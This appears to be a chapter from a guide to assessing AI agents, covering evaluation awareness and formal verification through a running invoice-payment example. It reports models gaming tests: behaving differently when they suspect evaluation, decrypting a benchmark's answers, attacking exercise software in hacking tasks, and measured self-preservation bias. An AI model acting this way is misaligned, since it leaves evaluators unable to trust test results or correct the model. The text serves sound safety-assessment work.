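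Asking directly probably overstates how often a model would consider the question without being asked. But a model could also hide its ability by answering dishonestly, and Li and colleagues had no test for that. The payment agent's assessor can still use the method to improve a test set. If the model can easily tell 200 test invoices from 200 real ones, the test invoices need to be more realistic. They might all have round amounts, or come from suppliers with names like "Acme".

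Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning to find out what it notices without being asked. *Value Leakage* (2026) publishes a scoring guide that counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" as well as remarks about being in a sandbox. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The search gives a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, because a model can do so without writing about it.

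### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has also looked in its models' internal activity for signs that they recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the recognition to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

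The 43% and AISI's 96% come from different tests and measure different things. Considering that a situation may be a test is much weaker than letting this affect a choice. But even the 43% doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for leaving this out. The criticism is fair because a reader of the audit can't adjust for an effect of unknown size and direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does list among its assessment's limitations that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

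Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, the results can be misleading for tests of ability as well as tests of conduct. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model was supposed to find obscure facts on the web, but recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the benchmark's answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence that the model can search well.

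A model may also cheat for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking exercises, for instance by attacking the software that ran the exercise. When asked afterwards, models said their behaviour was wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a score, and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. It treats its counts of attempts as minimums, because the monitor that finds them can miss some.

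### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test, mention it in its output, and behave differently because of it. Any of these can happen without the others, and only a change in behaviour makes a test result misleading. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for studying them separately.

The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested and measure what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%. These are quick results from a single task, and peralice calls them tentative. The small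 change for Fable 5.1 could mean that being tested doesn't affect its behaviour, or that it had already recognised the test without the extra line.

OpenAI's results were different. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work, and found that all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

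This could easily happen to the payment agent. If a suspicious invoice looks artificial, the model may treat it as a test of how quickly it processes invoices, and pay it. It might have stopped to check the same invoice in real work, so the test would make the agent look less safe than it is.

The size of the effect varies between studies. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which the same kind of edit had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. There is probably no general correction factor, so an assessor has to measure the effect for each model and task.

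### Correcting for test recognition

Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the direction that represents being tested from the activations of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, and the model's measured bias towards preserving itself stayed almost the same. Strengthening that direction instead reduced the measured bias from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the share of responses that mentioned testing from 0.8% to 5.2%.

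The first result offers limited reassurance, because the model so rarely mentioned tests that it may have had little recognition of them to suppress. The second suggests that a model can look better than it is when it recognizes a test. Neither result is conclusive, because steering activations can also change other things.

A cruder correction needs no access to the model's internals. The assessor can count only the tests in which the model showed no sign of recognition. Suppose the payment agent's model had suspected a test in 96% of the 3,000 clean runs, the rate that AISI found for Mythos 5.2. That leaves 120 runs, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to

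3 / 120 = 2.5%

Even this may be too optimistic. The 120 remaining runs are not a random sample, because the model probably failed to suspect a test mostly when the invoice was routine, and in some of these runs it may have suspected one without saying so. But excluding the other 2,880 runs is too strict if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic encourages this consistency in its document on how Claude should behave, which cheema quotes. If the company could show that the payment agent is consistent in this way, all 3,000 runs would count again.

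The most direct way to check a test is to compare its results with real use, as OpenAI has begun to do regularly. This works for common behaviour, such as ignoring a warning, but not for an attack that has never happened. It also comes too late to help in deciding whether to deploy the model.

Good results lose more of their value as evidence than bad ones if the agent recognizes that it is being tested. An agent that steals money in a test has shown that it can do so under some circumstances, even if its reasoning treated the money as fictional.

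### Interval bounds

A proof covers every input in a stated range, so it doesn't depend on sampling or on how the model behaves during testing. The simplest method passes the whole range through the network at once.

Take a tiny mail filter that receives two numbers for each invoice, x₁ for how unusual the amount is and x₂ for how new the account is. It has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and blocks the invoice if its output y is above a threshold:

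h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

For an invoice with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the output is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Suppose the filter blocks any invoice with an output above 0.3, and a fraudster can shift x₁ and x₂ by up to 0.1 each. The assessor wants to know whether any such shift gets the invoice past the filter.

1. The inputs lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7 for x₁ and 0.3 to 0.5 for x₂.
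2. The sum x₁ + x₂ is lowest when both are lowest and highest when both are highest, so h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. The difference x₁ − x₂ is lowest at 0.5 − 0.5 and highest at 0.7 − 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4.
4. The output is lowest when h₁ is lowest and h₂ is highest, so y lies between 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

The output never falls below 0.4, so the filter blocks the invoice whatever the fraudster does within these limits. This calculation took a few additions and covers infinitely many inputs.

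With a threshold of 0.5, the method cannot prove that the filter blocks every version of the invoice, although it does. Step 4 combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and no invoice can have both values. Within these ranges x₁ is at least x₂, so y simplifies to (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and its true minimum is 0.6.

Interval bounds therefore never certify a false property, but they can be too loose to certify a true one. They tend to get looser with each layer, and in a deep network the final range can be too wide to be useful. Developers can train a network so that its intervals stay narrow, but this usually makes the network less accurate. Other methods track how each neuron depends on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds but requires more computation.

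### Why exact answers are expensive

A neuron of the form max(0, z) outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise, and an exact method has to account for whichever of these cases can occur. Once every neuron's case is known, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard software can find its minimum quickly. In the example, z was never negative for either neuron, so there was only one case to examine.

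For many neurons in a larger network, the sign of z will vary within the range. With k such neurons, there are up to 2^k combinations of cases. Thirty neurons allow more than a billion, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. The obstacle here is computing time, whereas Rice's theorem rules out a general algorithm however long it runs.

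Practical tools avoid checking most of the combinations. They start with bounds that are quick to compute, and if these are too loose, they split one neuron into its two cases and compute new bounds for each. They repeat this until they have a proof, find a counterexample or run out of time.

In 2017 Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons. The annual competition for verification tools has since included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and tools have proved some properties about small changes to its input images. Most networks with such proofs by 2026 were much smaller than VGG-16, whereas the model behind a capable agent has many billions of weights. Agents are also harder to verify because they run their networks thousands of times in one task and read new outside text between runs.

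### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for larger networks by changing the system that needs verifying. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published the standard version in 2019. To classify a picture, the software makes many copies, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

A small change to the picture barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change smaller than

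R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is ordinary straight-line distance, with each pixel value as one dimension, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it by sampling, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. If the network gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, p_A is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives an R of about 1.23. If it gives the same answer for all of 100,000 copies, R rises only to about 1.9. Each certified decision requires running the network thousands of times.

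The method doesn't use the classifier's internals, so size matters much less. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues applied it to a noise-removing model and an image classifier with over 850 million weights in total. They certified the correct answer for 71% of test pictures against changes of up to 0.5. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows changing a single colour value by half its full range, or changing every value by about a third of one brightness step, which is too small for a person to see.

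Because this kind of noise can't be added to words, versions of the method for text delete or replace words at random. They guarantee that the answer stays the same if an attacker changes no more than a few words. This would protect a mail filter against a fraudster who slightly rewords a known scam, but the guarantee doesn't cover a fraudster who writes a new email.

### The property written down

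A proof covers only the property it states. A proof that an image classifier's answer doesn't change when each pixel changes by at most 1% does not cover rotated images. It also does not show that the original answer was right, since a classifier that always answers "stop sign" satisfies the same property. A robustness proof for one email gives no information about a backdoor whose trigger lies outside the certified range.

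The proof also concerns a mathematical description of the network. Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, while real hardware rounds its results. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this difference to construct inputs that fooled networks a verifier had certified as robust. The assessor also needs evidence that the running network is the verified one, which hashes and attestation can help provide.

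Many of the properties that matter most for an agent, such as not helping a fraudster, have no mathematical form. The assessor can prove more about the ordinary code around the model, for example that the payment service never sends money to an account missing from the supplier database.

A proof of this property would rule out a class of attacks, including every attempt to persuade the agent by email to pay an unknown account. But the 40,000-euro payment satisfied the property, because the fraudster had used the clerk's password to replace the supplier's account number in the database. The company could strengthen the property by also requiring a recorded phone confirmation for every changed account. It could then prove that the payment service refuses to pay until that record exists, but no proof about the software could establish that the person who made the record had phoned the supplier.
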